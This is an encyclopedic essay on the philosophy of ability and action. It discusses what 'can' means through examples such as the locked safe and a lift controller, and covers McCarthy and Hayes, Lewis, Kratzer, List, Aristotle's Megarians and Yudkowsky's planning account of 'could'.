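# Physically possible actions and the ability to achieve a goal

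## The question and the terms it needs

A physically possible action is one that the laws of nature, the agent's body and the agent's surroundings allow, whether or not the agent chooses to do it. The ability to achieve a goal requires more than a physically possible action that would achieve it. It may be physically possible for a person to move her hands in a way that would get her what she wants, yet she may still be unable, in an ordinary sense of the word, to get it. Philosophers of action try to say what else ability requires. Moral philosophers need an answer too, because many of them hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. On that view, which duties a person has depends partly on what "can" means.

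An example in *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz, 2020), borrowed from Erik Carlson's *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999), illustrates the difference. A woman named Maisy is in front of a locked safe. By opening it, she could prevent a tragedy without significant sacrifice. She doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. Her hands and the dial work, and she could dial any ten-digit number, including this one. Can she open the safe?

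The natural answer is no. Nobody would blame her for letting the tragedy happen, and advising her to open the safe would be pointless, though an adviser who knew the combination might sensibly tell her to dial 448-961-5237. Trying every combination would not help either, because ten digits make ten billion combinations, which at ten seconds each would take her more than three thousand years.

In another sense, though, the answer is yes. She can dial 448-961-5237, and opening the safe takes nothing else. Schwarz holds that "Maisy can open the safe" has both readings, and that the false one comes to mind first partly because the true one is so trivial. Everybody takes for granted that she can control her fingers well enough to work a dial. In another of his examples, neither reading is trivial. Charley can play the *Moonlight Sonata*, but he doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piano piece.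 In one sense he can play Eddie's favourite piece, and this is worth saying because most people can't play the sonata. In the other sense he can't, because if someone asked him for Eddie's favourite with no further hint, he would not know where to start.

### Agents, actions and goals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. Very loosely, anything that brings about a change acts, as a fire acts on the log it burns. Philosophers usually reserve "agent" for a being that does things intentionally, and Maisy is a clear example.

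It is harder to say what makes something an action. Wittgenstein asked what there is to raising one's arm besides the arm's going up. There must be something more, since a sleeper's arm can go up because somebody tickles him. The standard answer, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is that an action is something the agent does intentionally under at least one description of it. Maisy acts when she turns the dial to see what happens, but not when a passing lorry jolts her hand against it.

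A goal is the end that an agent pursues in acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. The haircut is his goal. On Davidson's account, this desire and Larry's belief that going to Gus is a way to get a haircut together explain his trip. The practical syllogism that Davidson and Anscombe took over from Aristotle also combines what the agent wants with how she thinks she can get it. Maisy has only the first part. She wants the safe open, but there is no particular number that she believes would open it if she dialled it.

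People do most things *by* doing other things. In an example of Davidson's, someone turns on a light by flipping a switch, and thereby alerts a burglar he didn't know was there. In one of Anscombe's, a man poisons a household by pumping water into the house, and he pumps the water by working a lever. Most philosophers have thought that such chains must end in a basic action, something the agent does without doing anything else first, since otherwise nobody could begin. They disagree about which actions are basic, but moving a finger is the usual candidate. Maisy would open the safe by dialling, and would dial by moving her fingers. She knows how her fingers move the dial, but the link between the number and the door lies in the lock's mechanism and holds whether or not she knows of it.

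Philosophers disagree about whether the dialling and the opening are one action or two. Anscombe and Davidson count one action with several descriptions, and Anscombe compared counting two to treating the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two men. Alvin Goldman counts two, because dialling and opening are different properties. Maisy's predicament seems much the same on either view. If there is one action, she can perform it, but she lacks the control to perform it *as* an opening of the safe. If there are two, she can certainly perform the dialling, but it is doubtful whether she can perform the opening.

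### Options and possible worlds

An option is one of the actions an agent chooses from. A walker at a fork in the path can go left or right but not both, and both are options whichever way she goes. Maisy has one option for each of the ten billion numbers, plus the options of walking away and calling a locksmith.

Schwarz proposes a test on which an agent's options are the acts she would have performed if her motives had been suitably different. The different motives must be ones she could reasonably have had. Someone with a severe fear of spiders may be unable even to intend to pick one up, and then picking it up is not an option for her. Maisy would have opened the safe if she had intended to dial 448-961-5237, so the test counts opening the safe as one of her options. She even knows that some intention open to her would do it. If opening the safe were an option in the sense that matters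 to duty, she would presumably be obliged to do it. Schwarz finds that implausible and concludes that the test counts too many acts as options when the question is what she ought to do.

Much of the literature states these matters in terms of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces them through Anne, who is working at her desk with music on. She believes that her room is part of a house, the house is part of a city, and so on, up to a situation that includes everything there is, which is the actual world. Things could have gone differently; for example, Anne might have had no music on. Each complete way things could go is a possible world. A statement is possibly true if it is true in at least one possible world, and necessarily true if it is true in all of them.

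Considering every possible world is far too permissive for claims about what someone can do, since in some worlds Maisy has X-ray vision and in others nobody ever invented locks. So one holds certain facts fixed, such as her build, the mechanism and the room she is in, and lets her choice vary. "Maisy can dial 448-961-5237" is then true because she dials it in some of the remaining worlds. But the safe opens in those same worlds, so they seem to make it equally true that she can open the safe. Schwarz starts from the puzzle of why anyone should then deny that she can open the safe but not that she can dial the number. His solution, in brief, is that accidental openings sometimes do not count.

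Charley can play the sonata because of his finger dexterity, muscle memory and years of practice in the actual world. Schwarz treats other possible worlds as a frame of reference for describing such facts. Using them this way doesn't commit anyone to the idea that abilities consist in what happens in those worlds.

### General and specific ability

"She can serve" may be true of a tennis player in one sense and false in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the two senses with two well-trained players. The first stands at the service line with a ball and racquet. She has everything she needs to serve, so she has the *specific ability* to do so. The second has the same training and has served many times before, but she has no racquet or ball and is miles from any court. She still has the *general ability* to serve but lacks the specific one.

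How general and specific ability are related is an open question. Several recent theorists start from general ability and treat specific ability as general ability plus something else, such as an opportunity to use it. John Maier has suggested the reverse, that a general ability is a specific ability the agent has across a certain range of circumstances. Schwarz doubts that "general" refers to a single thing. If Charley, a pianist, breaks his arm, he can still play the piano in the sense that he keeps his skill, but in another sense he can't until the arm heals. One can even say "Charley can play the piano" of a man who has never had a lesson, if the topic is which instruments a disability would allow him to learn.

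The distinction is hard to apply to Maisy. She has the specific ability to dial the right number, because she is at the safe and her hands work. Whether she has the specific ability to *open* the safe depends on what counts as a prerequisite. A racquet counts for the tennis player, but it is unclear whether the combination counts for Maisy, since all she needs is to know it.

### Four questions

Four questions apply to any agent, action and goal. Is the action physically possible? Are its prerequisites in place? Does the agent know about the action and its effects? Would the agent achieve the goal by taking the action, and not by luck? The answer to each can be "no" in ordinary cases.

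| Question | A case in which the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is the action physically possible? | A truck blocks a man's drive, and he wants to lift it out of the way with his bare hands. |
| Are its prerequisites in place? | A trained tennis player wants to practise her serve, miles from a court and without a racquet. |
| Does the agent know of it and of what it would bring about? | A hotel guest wants to ring home. Pressing 9 first would give her an outside line, but she has no idea of this. |
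| Would the agent achieve the goal through it, and not by luck? | A player needs a six, throws a fair die and gets one. |

*I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) uses the truck example to separate what an agent can do from what is merely conceivable. We can imagine a man lifting a truck, but he can't actually do it. The line between this case and the tennis player's is not sharp, because while she has no racquet, its absence prevents her from serving about as firmly as his lack of strength prevents him from lifting the truck. Asking about prerequisites examines physical possibility item by item, and it shows which obstacles the agent could easily remove, for example by buying a racquet.

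The question about knowledge has two parts, because a person may be unaware of an action, or may be aware of it without knowing that it would achieve the goal. The hotel guest may never have thought of pressing 9. Maisy knows she could dial all sorts of numbers but doesn't know which one opens the door.

The player who rolls a six knows what she is doing and why, and she gets the six by throwing the die. According to Alfred Mele, whose distinction is reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she was able to roll a six in the simple sense that people are able to do whatever they in fact do, but she lacked the intentional ability, which requires some control over the outcome. How much control it requires is contentious, and Matthew Mandelkern has recently objected to the idea that "able" has this more demanding sense at all. Maisy would be in the die-thrower's position if the first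 number she tried happened to be 448-961-5237.

The question about knowledge is the hardest of the four, because philosophers dispute whether ability requires knowledge at all. The safe example entered the literature through this dispute. *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (Howard-Snyder 1997) argues against the doctrine that people always ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. Howard-Snyder objected that people mostly cannot do this, and she drew an analogy with chess. She cannot beat Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, even though she can make each individual move and some sequence of moves she could play would defeat him. Carlson replied by doubting that people are typically unable to produce the best consequences. In *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999), Howard-Snyder answered that her critics' distinctions between senses of "can" and "ought"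 did not rescue the doctrine. Andrić (2016) later returned to the exchange.

On Vranas's definition, an agent can do something if she has both the ability and the opportunity, and ability includes skills, physical capacities and knowledge. A person who has never learned chess therefore cannot play it, even if she is physically capable of moving the pieces in ways that happen to obey the rules. But the knowledge required is knowledge of how to do the thing, and an agent may have that without knowing that she can do it. For example, a chess player may be able to beat an opponent whom she wrongly believes to be too strong for her.

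## What it means for an action to be physically possible

A man can't lift a truck with his bare hands, but no law of nature rules out a body strong enough to do it. Whether the lift is "physically possible" depends on whether we hold his actual strength fixed. Whenever we say what is physically possible, we hold some facts fixed and let others vary, and there are three common ways to choose which.

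A simple passenger lift shows the differences well, because nobody disputes how it works. Suppose the lift serves a ground floor and four floors above it, with no basement. At regular steps, its controller sends the motor one of three signals. UP moves the car up one floor, DOWN moves it down one floor, and HOLD keeps it where it is. If someone above the car has called the lift, the controller sends UP. If only someone below has called, it sends DOWN, and otherwise it sends HOLD. Nothing in the machine is random. The car is now at the ground floor and someone on the third floor has just pressed the button, so the controller is about to send UP.

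How many of the three movements are possible at the next step depends on what we hold fixed. On the *law-only* reading, we hold fixed only the laws of nature, and all three movements are possible, since no law forbids a deeper shaft. On the *full-state* reading, we also hold fixed the complete state of the world just before the signal, including the charge in every wire of the controller, and only the upward movement is possible. On the *open-choice* reading, we hold fixed the laws, the machinery and the building, but not which signal the controller sends. The car can then go up or stay, but it can't go down, because there is a concrete slab underneath it.

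| Reading | What we hold fixed | Possible movements |
|---|---|---|
| Law-only | The laws of nature | Up, down, stay |
| Open-choice | The laws, the machinery and the building | Up, stay |
| Full-state | The laws and the complete state of the world just before the signal | Up |

The open-choice count depends on what we count as an action. The controller moves the car by sending a signal, and it can send DOWN when the car is on the ground floor, though the car would not move. On that floor, it therefore has three possible signals but only two possible movements. On the second floor, it would have three of each.

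For a person, the open-choice reading holds fixed her body and her surroundings, including the tools within her reach, and leaves her decision free. Schwarz gives a reason for this division when the question is what she ought to do. Advice is meant to change her intentions, which respond to reasons, but an adviser has to accept her physiology and environment as constraints because they don't respond to reasons.

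### Determinism and open options

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, the full-state reading never leaves more than one action possible. Any possible world with our laws and exactly the present state of our world has the same future as ours, so the controller sends UP there too. The same argument applies to the walker at the fork in the path. If she is going to turn left, she turns left in every such world, so turning right is impossible for her.

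List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, derives a conflict from this result. An agent must sometimes face a choice between several courses of action, but in a deterministic universe the laws only ever permit one. If both claims are true, a deterministic universe contains no agents. Helen Steward, whose work List discusses, accepts this conclusion. She argues that to act is to settle something that was not settled before, such as whether one has coffee or tea, and that under determinism everything was settled long ago.

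Physicists have not settled whether determinism is true. On the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, a uranium atom decays at a random moment, whereas on the interpretation of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, variables that we can't observe fix the moment. But randomness would not obviously give an agent more control over what happens. Suppose an engineer adds a half-silvered mirror to the lift controller, so that it sends UP if a particle of light passes through and HOLD if the particle bounces back. If the particle's path is truly random, two movements are now possible even on the full-state reading, yet the controller has no more influence over where the car goes than it had before. List makes the same point about people. A random event in someone's brain might tip her towards tea, but this would not put the choice under her control, a difficulty that Alfred Mele calls the luck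 problem.

Some philosophers give up one of the claims that produce the conflict. Patricia and Paul Churchland have argued that intentional agency has no place in a scientific picture of the world. Karin Boxer has proposed an understanding of agency that doesn't need open possibilities. Steward rejects determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that actions exercise "two-way powers", which an agent can use or not use at a given moment even if all prior conditions stay the same. So her view requires more than one action to be possible even on the full-state reading.

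We can talk about options in deliberation while assuming much less than this. To compare where the left and right paths lead, the walker has to treat taking either one as possible. On the full-state reading, at most one action is possible, and she would have to know which one before she had decided. The open-choice reading allows both. It is also consistent with determinism, because it includes worlds that differ from ours in what she decides, and therefore in something that led to the decision. Steward and her opponents still disagree about whether options in this sense are enough for moral responsibility.

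### Replacing the agent's outputs

The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) gave the open-choice reading an exact form in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by evaluating the results of the different actions it can take. This required a formal sense of "can" in which even a deterministic machine has alternatives.

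"Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) treats the world as a system of automata that have internal states and send one another signals. Time runs in steps, and the state of each automaton at step *t* + 1 depends only on its state and incoming signals at step *t*. To determine what an automaton *p* can do in a situation *s*, the paper replaces *p*'s outputs with external inputs that may take any values. Then *can(p, π, s)* is true if some sequence of signals on these inputs would eventually bring the system into a state that satisfies the condition π, such as "the box is under the bananas", whether or not *p* would in fact have sent those signals.

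McCarthy and Hayes illustrate this with three boxes whose states are numbers, all starting at 0. At each step, box 2 adds to its number the signal from box 1 plus twice the signal from box 3. Box 1 sends a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step. Box 3 always sends 0. So box 2 goes through the states 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, never state 1. But box 1 can put it in state 1, because if we cut box 1's output line and send a 1 at the first step instead of a 2, box 2 moves to 0 + 1 + (2 × 0) = 1. Box 3 can't do this, because the 2 from box 1 already takes box 2 past 1, and a signal from box 3 could only add to it.

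We apply the definition to the lift by cutting the wire between the controller and the motor. With three possible signals at each step, there are 27 sequences of signals over three steps. Only one of them, UP three times, takes the car from the ground floor to the third, but one is enough for us to say that the controller can bring the car there. With another step, it can bring the car to the fourth floor, although nobody has called from there and the car will not go. It can't bring the car to a basement, because no sequence of signals takes the car there.

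The passengers' calls come from outside the system, and McCarthy and Hayes offer two ways of handling such inputs without choosing between them. The first requires a single sequence of outputs that achieves the goal whatever the inputs are. The second lets the outputs depend on the inputs. Suppose the goal is for the car to be at the caller's floor exactly four steps after the call. No fixed sequence achieves this for every caller, but a controller whose outputs depend on which button was pressed can.

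On both versions, what a box can do depends on its place in the system, not on what is inside it. If the controller's chip burns out and it sends HOLD forever, it still "can" bring the car to the third floor, because the right signals on its wire would bring the car there. McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counterintuitive when the box is a person. They suggest treating the person as several boxes and choosing where to draw the boundaries between them.

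If we cut at the joints, we can answer questions such as whether he could fit through a given hole. But we also have to say that he can jump over a building, because some motion of his joints would take him over it. If we cut where the nerves reach the muscles, the limits of his muscles count, so he can no longer jump over the building. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned to, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. They suggest that the cut that best matches ordinary usage would be behind a hypothetical "organ of will", which makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain. His knowledge of particular facts is stored in the rest of the brain, so he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. We would still say that he could dial those particular digits if we were asked about them specifically.

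"Can" could be narrowed until a person can do only what he actually does, as on the full-state reading under determinism. McCarthy and Hayes remark that the word would then be superfluous. They think that no single notion of "can" is best and that each of the cuts is useful in some circumstances.

The lift also shows that placing the cut at the output wire ignores whether the controller has the information it needs. Suppose that a service hatch in the shaft opens after a certain series of eight signals. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 series of that length, and the controller's program contains no information about the hatch or the series that opens it. By the definition, the controller can still open the hatch, just as Maisy at the safe can dial the right number without knowing that it is right. Moving the cut to an organ of will helps with people, but a controller this simple has no separate store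 of knowledge that a cut could leave in place. McCarthy and Hayes deal with knowledge separately, by asking whether a strategy is *feasible* for the person who would carry it out.

What an automaton can achieve also depends on how we divide the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who looks at a room full of people, groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another, and so gets different answers about what each can achieve. They reply that very few systems split into parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, and that a system that splits in one such way is very unlikely to split in another. So the usual division into separate people and things is probably not arbitrary. A related difficulty is that the definition leaves out how the agent came to act differently. A man asked how he would feel tonight if he had challenged someone to a duel may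 answer that it depends on whether the words popped out of his mouth inexplicably or he had been given a drug that made him belligerent. For this reason McCarthy and Hayes regard the result of an action that nobody takes as defined only within a representation of the world, and they call this a blemish on their formalism.

### The facts that the context holds fixed

On another approach, the right reading depends on the context. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) holds that to say something can happen is to say that its happening is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts. An ape can't speak Finnish, but Lewis can, in the sense that his larynx and nervous system are compatible with his speaking it. If we also count the fact that he has had no training in Finnish, he can't speak it.

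The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed a similar account in more detail. In terms of possible worlds, "she can do it" is true if she does it in at least one world that agrees with ours on the relevant facts. The three readings of "physically possible" then differ in which facts count as relevant, and they are only three of many possible selections. A passenger who says that the lift can't go below the ground floor is holding the concrete slab fixed. An engineer considering digging a basement may hold only the motor and the cable fixed, and so can truly say that the lift can go lower.

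Some uses of "can't" don't fit this pattern. Someone who says "I can't come to the party; I have to look after my children" is physically able to come. As Schwarz explains, Kratzer handles such cases by taking the worlds that agree on the relevant facts and ranking them by how well they satisfy certain norms or goals. The speaker can come only if she comes in some of the top-ranked worlds, but in all of them she is at home with the children. This approach also handles a sentence that none of McCarthy and Hayes's cuts can account for, "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings".

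Lewis used his account to defend the possibility of time travel. In his example, Tim travels back to 1920 to kill his grandfather, who died in bed in 1957, and lies in wait for him one day in 1921. Tim has a good rifle, long practice and a clear shot at twenty yards, so by ordinary standards he can kill him. He also can't, because his grandfather survived. Lewis sees no contradiction, because we reach the two verdicts by holding different facts fixed. If an ordinary sniper of equal skill missed a man who then lived until 1934, we would say that the sniper could have killed him. We leave out the victim's later life because facts about the future don't normally count when we say what somebody can do.

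Lewis accuses fatalists, who argue that we can do only what we in fact do, of relying on facts that don't count. In his example, he was not going to vote Republican that autumn, and a fatalist might argue that he couldn't, since it was already true in 1548 that he wouldn't. Lewis replies that this is a fact about the future disguised as one about the past. The same reply is harder to use against the argument from determinism. The call stored in the lift controller's memory is plainly a fact about the present, and together with the laws it rules out every signal except UP. A defender of open options has to say that such facts don't count in ordinary contexts even though they are about the present.

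Peter van Inwagen has argued that nobody can settle whether ability is compatible with determinism by defining ability so that the two are compatible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards any such definition as a premise that needs its own defence, because arguments that determinism leaves no open options are also arguments against the definition. The encyclopedia suggests that someone already unconvinced by those arguments may still use the definition to work out how abilities and determinism fit together.

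Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects to the account itself. He takes "compatible" to mean logically compatible and points out that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it. An ape's speaking Finnish is likewise logically compatible with the facts about its larynx. Holding the laws of nature fixed as well might rule out the ape's speaking Finnish, but it doesn't obviously rule out Lewis's, because a man with a normal larynx could produce a string of correct Finnish sentences by an enormous fluke without breaking any of those laws. As with Maisy's safe, this suggests that compatibility with the facts is too weak a test unless we also exclude accidents.

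Another worry is that Lewis and Kratzer explain how we use the word "can" without explaining what an ability is. It would be odd if a woman's ability to ride a bicycle depended on what interests the people talking about her. Defenders can answer that only the meaning of the sentence changes with the context. Whether her legs are strong and whether someone has stolen her bicycle are facts about her and her situation that don't depend on who is talking.

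### Several courses open for agents, one for physics

List tries to show that alternatives are real and not just a product of what speakers ignore. His argument has three steps.

- We can't explain human behaviour without treating people as agents. To explain why a taxi driver takes passengers where they ask to go, we refer to what he wants and believes, and a description of his particles would miss the point of what he does.
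- Such explanations presuppose alternatives. They tell us why someone kept an appointment *rather than* missing it, and there would be nothing to explain if missing it had not been a possibility.
- These alternatives don't conflict with determinism in physics, because each level of description has its own notion of possibility.

The last step relies on the fact that one higher-level state can correspond to many lower-level states. If we describe the lift only by the floor the car is on, "ground floor" covers many detailed states, some with a call waiting upstairs and others without. The system is deterministic at the detailed level because each detailed state has exactly one successor, but it branches under the coarser description because the car sometimes goes up next from the ground floor and sometimes stays. List calls what is possible at the level at which we describe people as agents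 *agential possibility*, and he argues that a person's future really is open at that level.

An obvious objection is that the branching appears only because the description leaves things out. A passenger who sees only the floor display may think the car could go either way, because the display doesn't show the calls. Anyone who looks inside the controller will find that only one movement was ever going to happen. List replies that the lower-level description is not the only correct one. In his view, it makes no sense to ask whether the world is deterministic without specifying a level, and a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another. If the human sciences need alternatives to explain what people do, then those alternatives are as well supported as anything else in those sciences.

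This is a good reply only if the higher-level description is indispensable. A description of almost any deterministic machine will branch if it leaves out enough detail. The lift has a better description, in terms of floors, calls and rules, which is still far above the level of physics and doesn't branch. So List's argument gives us no reason to think that the controller has open alternatives, whereas by McCarthy and Hayes's definition it has three signals to choose from. For people there may be no better description of this kind. Psychologists don't have a theory that predicts exactly what a person will do from her beliefs and desires, and List thinks that explanations by reasons presuppose a choice in any case. A critic can still insist that the taxi driver's brain is in one detailed state, from which only one action follows. List would say that this switches from the level of agents to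 the level of physics, but that won't satisfy a critic who thinks that responsibility depends on the physics.

### Starting from the agent

Another approach to the conflict is to assume that there are agents who observe, calculate and act, and then ask what determinism could mean for them. A walker can make the statement "I will go left" false by going right, so she can't regard it as a law. She also can't regard "I will do whatever this formula yields" as a law if she can work out the formula in time to do something else.

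A small change to the lift shows that this is consistent with determinism. If the controller has an extra input that carries a forecast of its next signal, and is programmed to send HOLD when the forecast is UP and UP when the forecast is anything else, then every forecast on that input will be wrong. The machine is still deterministic, and an engineer can predict its signal correctly every time if she sends it a fixed forecast and keeps her real prediction to herself.

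An agent can't escape determinism by simulating herself completely and then doing the opposite. If she runs the simulation step by step at her own speed, it won't reach the moment of action until that moment has passed. A faster machine could finish earlier, but telling her the result would change what she observes, so the machine would have to simulate her hearing the answer before it had the answer. On this account, determinism and free choice are compatible because an agent can't know her own action before she has chosen it.

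McCarthy and Hayes rely on a similar thought. They point out that a program that decides by reasoning has not yet computed its output, so it can appropriately consider itself able to do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. But they start with a physical system and derive the program's alternatives by cutting its wires, whereas the agent-first account starts with the alternatives and explains physical laws through them. For example, saying that a match lights when struck means, in part, that someone able to strike it could test the claim. Because the agent-first account assumes the capacity to act, we can't use it to determine whether the lift controller has that capacity.

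## Why actions that are never performed must be counted

Some Greek philosophers held that a thing can act only while it is acting, so a man who isn't building can't build. The full-state reading has much the same result if determinism is true. If these philosophers were right, nobody would be able to do anything except what she does, so there would be no unperformed actions to count.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle attributes the view to the Megarians, a circle that went back to Euclid of Megara (a companion of Socrates, not the geometer). He gives no names. Scholars have usually taken his target to be Diodorus Cronus, who was famous for his arguments against motion. But Chame (2022) explains in *On the Megarians of Metaphysics IX 3* that Aristotle probably wrote the passage between 335 and 323 BC, and on one dating Diodorus lived until at least 285, so he would have been a young man. Giannantoni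 therefore suggested that the target was Eubulides of Miletus or someone close to him. Eubulides invented logical puzzles and often attacked Aristotle. Chame sees several reasons to favour this suggestion.

Aristotle replies with the example of a builder. To be a builder is to be able to build, so on the Megarian view a man stops being a builder whenever he puts down his tools. But people acquire a craft only by learning it, and lose it only by forgetting, by accident or through the passage of time. A builder who stops for lunch has not lost his craft in any of these ways, and he doesn't learn it again before he goes back to work. The Megarians can't explain how he got it back. They would also have to say that a man who is sitting is unable to get up, and so will sit for ever, and that people go blind many times a day, whenever they are not seeing.

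A Megarian could answer the builder example by granting that the man keeps his craft, a general ability, while he eats, and denying only that he has the specific ability to build at that time. The sitting man is harder for her to explain, because he has healthy legs and nothing is holding him down. She could say that he is unable to stand until he decides to. But then "he can stand" would mean no more than "he is standing", and we would need another word for the difference between him and a man with paralysed legs.

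Aristotle's test is that a thing can do something if its doing so would involve nothing impossible. Philo, a pupil of Diodorus, used an even looser test, by which a log at the bottom of the sea is capable of burning although the water prevents it. So Philo and the Megarians disagreed both about unperformed actions and about how much of the surroundings to hold fixed.

Aristotle's objections only make the Megarian view look absurd. Four other arguments show what we need unperformed actions for. They concern how agents choose, how we assess their choices, how we diagnose failures, and how we tell whether an action made a difference.

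### Choosing an action

The argument from choosing has two premises and a conclusion.

- A procedure that selects an action for its consequences has to work out what would follow from each of several actions.
- The actions exclude one another, so the agent performs at most one of them.
- Therefore, the procedure has to work out the consequences of actions that the agent never performs.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, bases his account of the word "could" on this argument. He starts with the simple planning programs of early artificial intelligence. The programmer gives the planner a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. In forward search, the planner collects states that it has found a way to reach from the start, and stops when the collection includes the goal.

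Suppose a driver in San Jose wants to get to Berkeley, and the planner has three drives to work with: San Jose to San Francisco, San Jose to Santa Cruz, and San Francisco to Berkeley. The planner's collection of reachable cities starts with only San Jose. The planner looks up the drives that start there and adds San Francisco and Santa Cruz. It then does the same for those two cities and adds Berkeley. Since Berkeley is the goal, the planner stops and reads off the route through San Francisco. The driver hasn't left yet and won't go to Santa Cruz, but the planner had to treat that drive the same way as the drive to San Francisco until it found which one led to Berkeley.

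Yudkowsky calls the states in the collection "reachable". Whatever a reachable state would lead to is also reachable, so if you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, you can break the window. The actions themselves count as reachable from the start, because otherwise the planner would have nothing to search. He suggests that human brains run a planning procedure like this, and that the feeling that we could do something is what it is like to have found a chain of actions that leads to it.

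People also rule out whole classes of states by reasoning. In one of his examples, the task is to cover at least one of three boards with 12 dominoes. Each board has one cell missing and 24 remaining. If we colour the cells alternately grey and yellow, every domino covers one cell of each colour. Only one board has equal numbers of grey and yellow cells, so we can rule out the other two without placing any dominoes.

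On this account, "I could" is short for "I could, if I wanted". Yudkowsky could step off a cliff in this sense, even if his brain makes it physically impossible that he will ever choose to. He distinguishes this from the "could" in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a small probability and doesn't mean that I could have one whenever I wanted.

Anna Salamon, who wrote about the same questions a year later, uses the name "could/would/should" for procedures that choose by comparison. Such a procedure lists the actions it *could* take, estimates the payoff each *would* bring, and selects the one with the highest estimate as the action it *should* take. She points out that we can build one around any made-up list of actions and any made-up payoffs, so the structure doesn't by itself make an agent successful. The estimates also have to be good, and it is not obvious what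 makes an estimate good when the action never happens.

An agent that learns by trial and error must still consider actions it doesn't perform, so such learning doesn't undermine the argument's first premise. For example, a commuter drives one route on Monday and another on Tuesday, and on Wednesday she takes whichever was faster. She has driven both routes, but her choice on Wednesday relies on a judgement about how long the slower one would take *that day*, when she doesn't drive it. Her earlier drives are evidence for that judgement.

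### Assessment, diagnosis and influence

Someone who wants as much money as possible takes a five-dollar note from a table. If she could have taken a ten-dollar note instead, she chose badly. If the five was the only money there, she did as well as anyone could. Her action and its result may be exactly the same in both cases. The only relevant difference is what else she could have done, so we can't assess her choice without counting an action she didn't perform.

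Some standards seem not to involve comparison. A witness who tells the truth has done her duty, whatever else she might have said. This limits the argument to assessments of how well someone chose among her options. But unperformed actions tend to matter even under a fixed standard when a person falls short of it. If a witness gives a false answer, we ask whether she could have given a true one, and anyone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" has to ask this before saying that she broke a duty. The argument also leaves open which unperformed actions to count. If dialling 448-961-5237 is among the options we use to assess Maisy, she chose terribly when she walked away from the safe.

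We need to count actions that are never performed in order to diagnose failures. Suppose a passenger on the third floor presses the button, and the lift car stays at the ground floor. A program error may have stopped the controller from sending UP, or the motor may have burnt out. The car behaves the same way in both cases, but the repairs are different. An engineer can find out which it is by disconnecting the controller and sending UP herself. If the car rises, the machinery could have brought it up, and the fault is in the controller's selection of signals. We make the same distinction with people. If a friend promised to ring and didn't, we want to know whether he had a working phone, because we reproach him if he could have rung but wouldn't, and sympathise if he couldn't.

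The engineer can't classify the burnt wire as an obstacle just by opening the motor and looking at it. The wire and the error in the program are both facts about the actual world, and both ensured that the car stayed down. The wire is an obstacle because it would have kept the car down *whatever* signal the controller sent, while the program kept it down only by sending the wrong one. So she has to consider signals that the controller did not send before she can sort the facts into obstacles and bad selections. The line is less clear in people. Schwarz's example of someone with a severe fear of spiders, who can't even intend to pick one up, lies somewhere between "would not" and "could not".

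We decide whether an action made a difference by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes a standard way to do this. A model contains an equation for each variable that calculates its value from the variables that influence it. To find out what would happen if someone acted differently, we delete the equation for her action, set the action to a value we choose, and recalculate everything that depends on it.

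A fictional case called the smoking lesion illustrates the method. A brain lesion makes people smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself does not cause cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than other people. To find out whether a particular woman's smoking affected her risk of cancer, we set her smoking to "no". Her lesion stays as it was, because it is a cause of her smoking and not an effect. Her risk comes out the same, so her smoking made no difference to it.

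In models of this kind, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves everything else unchanged. So if we compare an action only with itself, we will always find that it made no difference. At least one side of the comparison has to be an action the agent didn't perform.

Suppose, however, that two passengers on the third floor press separate call buttons at the same moment. The lift would still have come if either one had not pressed, so neither press made a difference. Yet it sounds wrong to say that neither passenger called the lift. We might do better to trace the current from each button to the controller, without comparing the presses with other actions. This case is a good reason to deny that causing something is always the same as making a difference to it. But the comparison still matters to a passenger deciding what to do, because she doesn't need to press if she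 sees that someone else is about to.

### Whether "reachable" already means "possible"

Yudkowsky challenges his readers to explain "could" without using "can", "able" or "possible". A critic may object that his own explanation fails this test because it uses "reachable", which means "able to be reached". The word does no harm in itself, because we can describe the planner as a program that adds items to a list, and a programmer could write it without thinking about possibility.

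The difficulty lies in the actions that the programmer gives the planner. Suppose she includes "lift the truck out of the drive by hand". The planner will label a clear drive as reachable, but the label is wrong because the man who is supposed to carry out the plan can't lift the truck. Forward search describes what happens in someone who believes that she could do something, but it doesn't explain what would make her belief correct.

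Yudkowsky holds that possibility is in the mind. He thinks that no arrangement of quarks corresponds to there being three apples on a table when there *could* have been four. But a driver who believes she could reach Berkeley by a washed-out road is wrong because she is mistaken about the road. Yudkowsky might reply that "the man can lift the truck" means that the truck would rise if the man's brain sent out the right commands. This replaces "can" with "would", which is no easier to explain. Aristotle's test has a similar limitation, because it explains "capable" in terms of "impossible".

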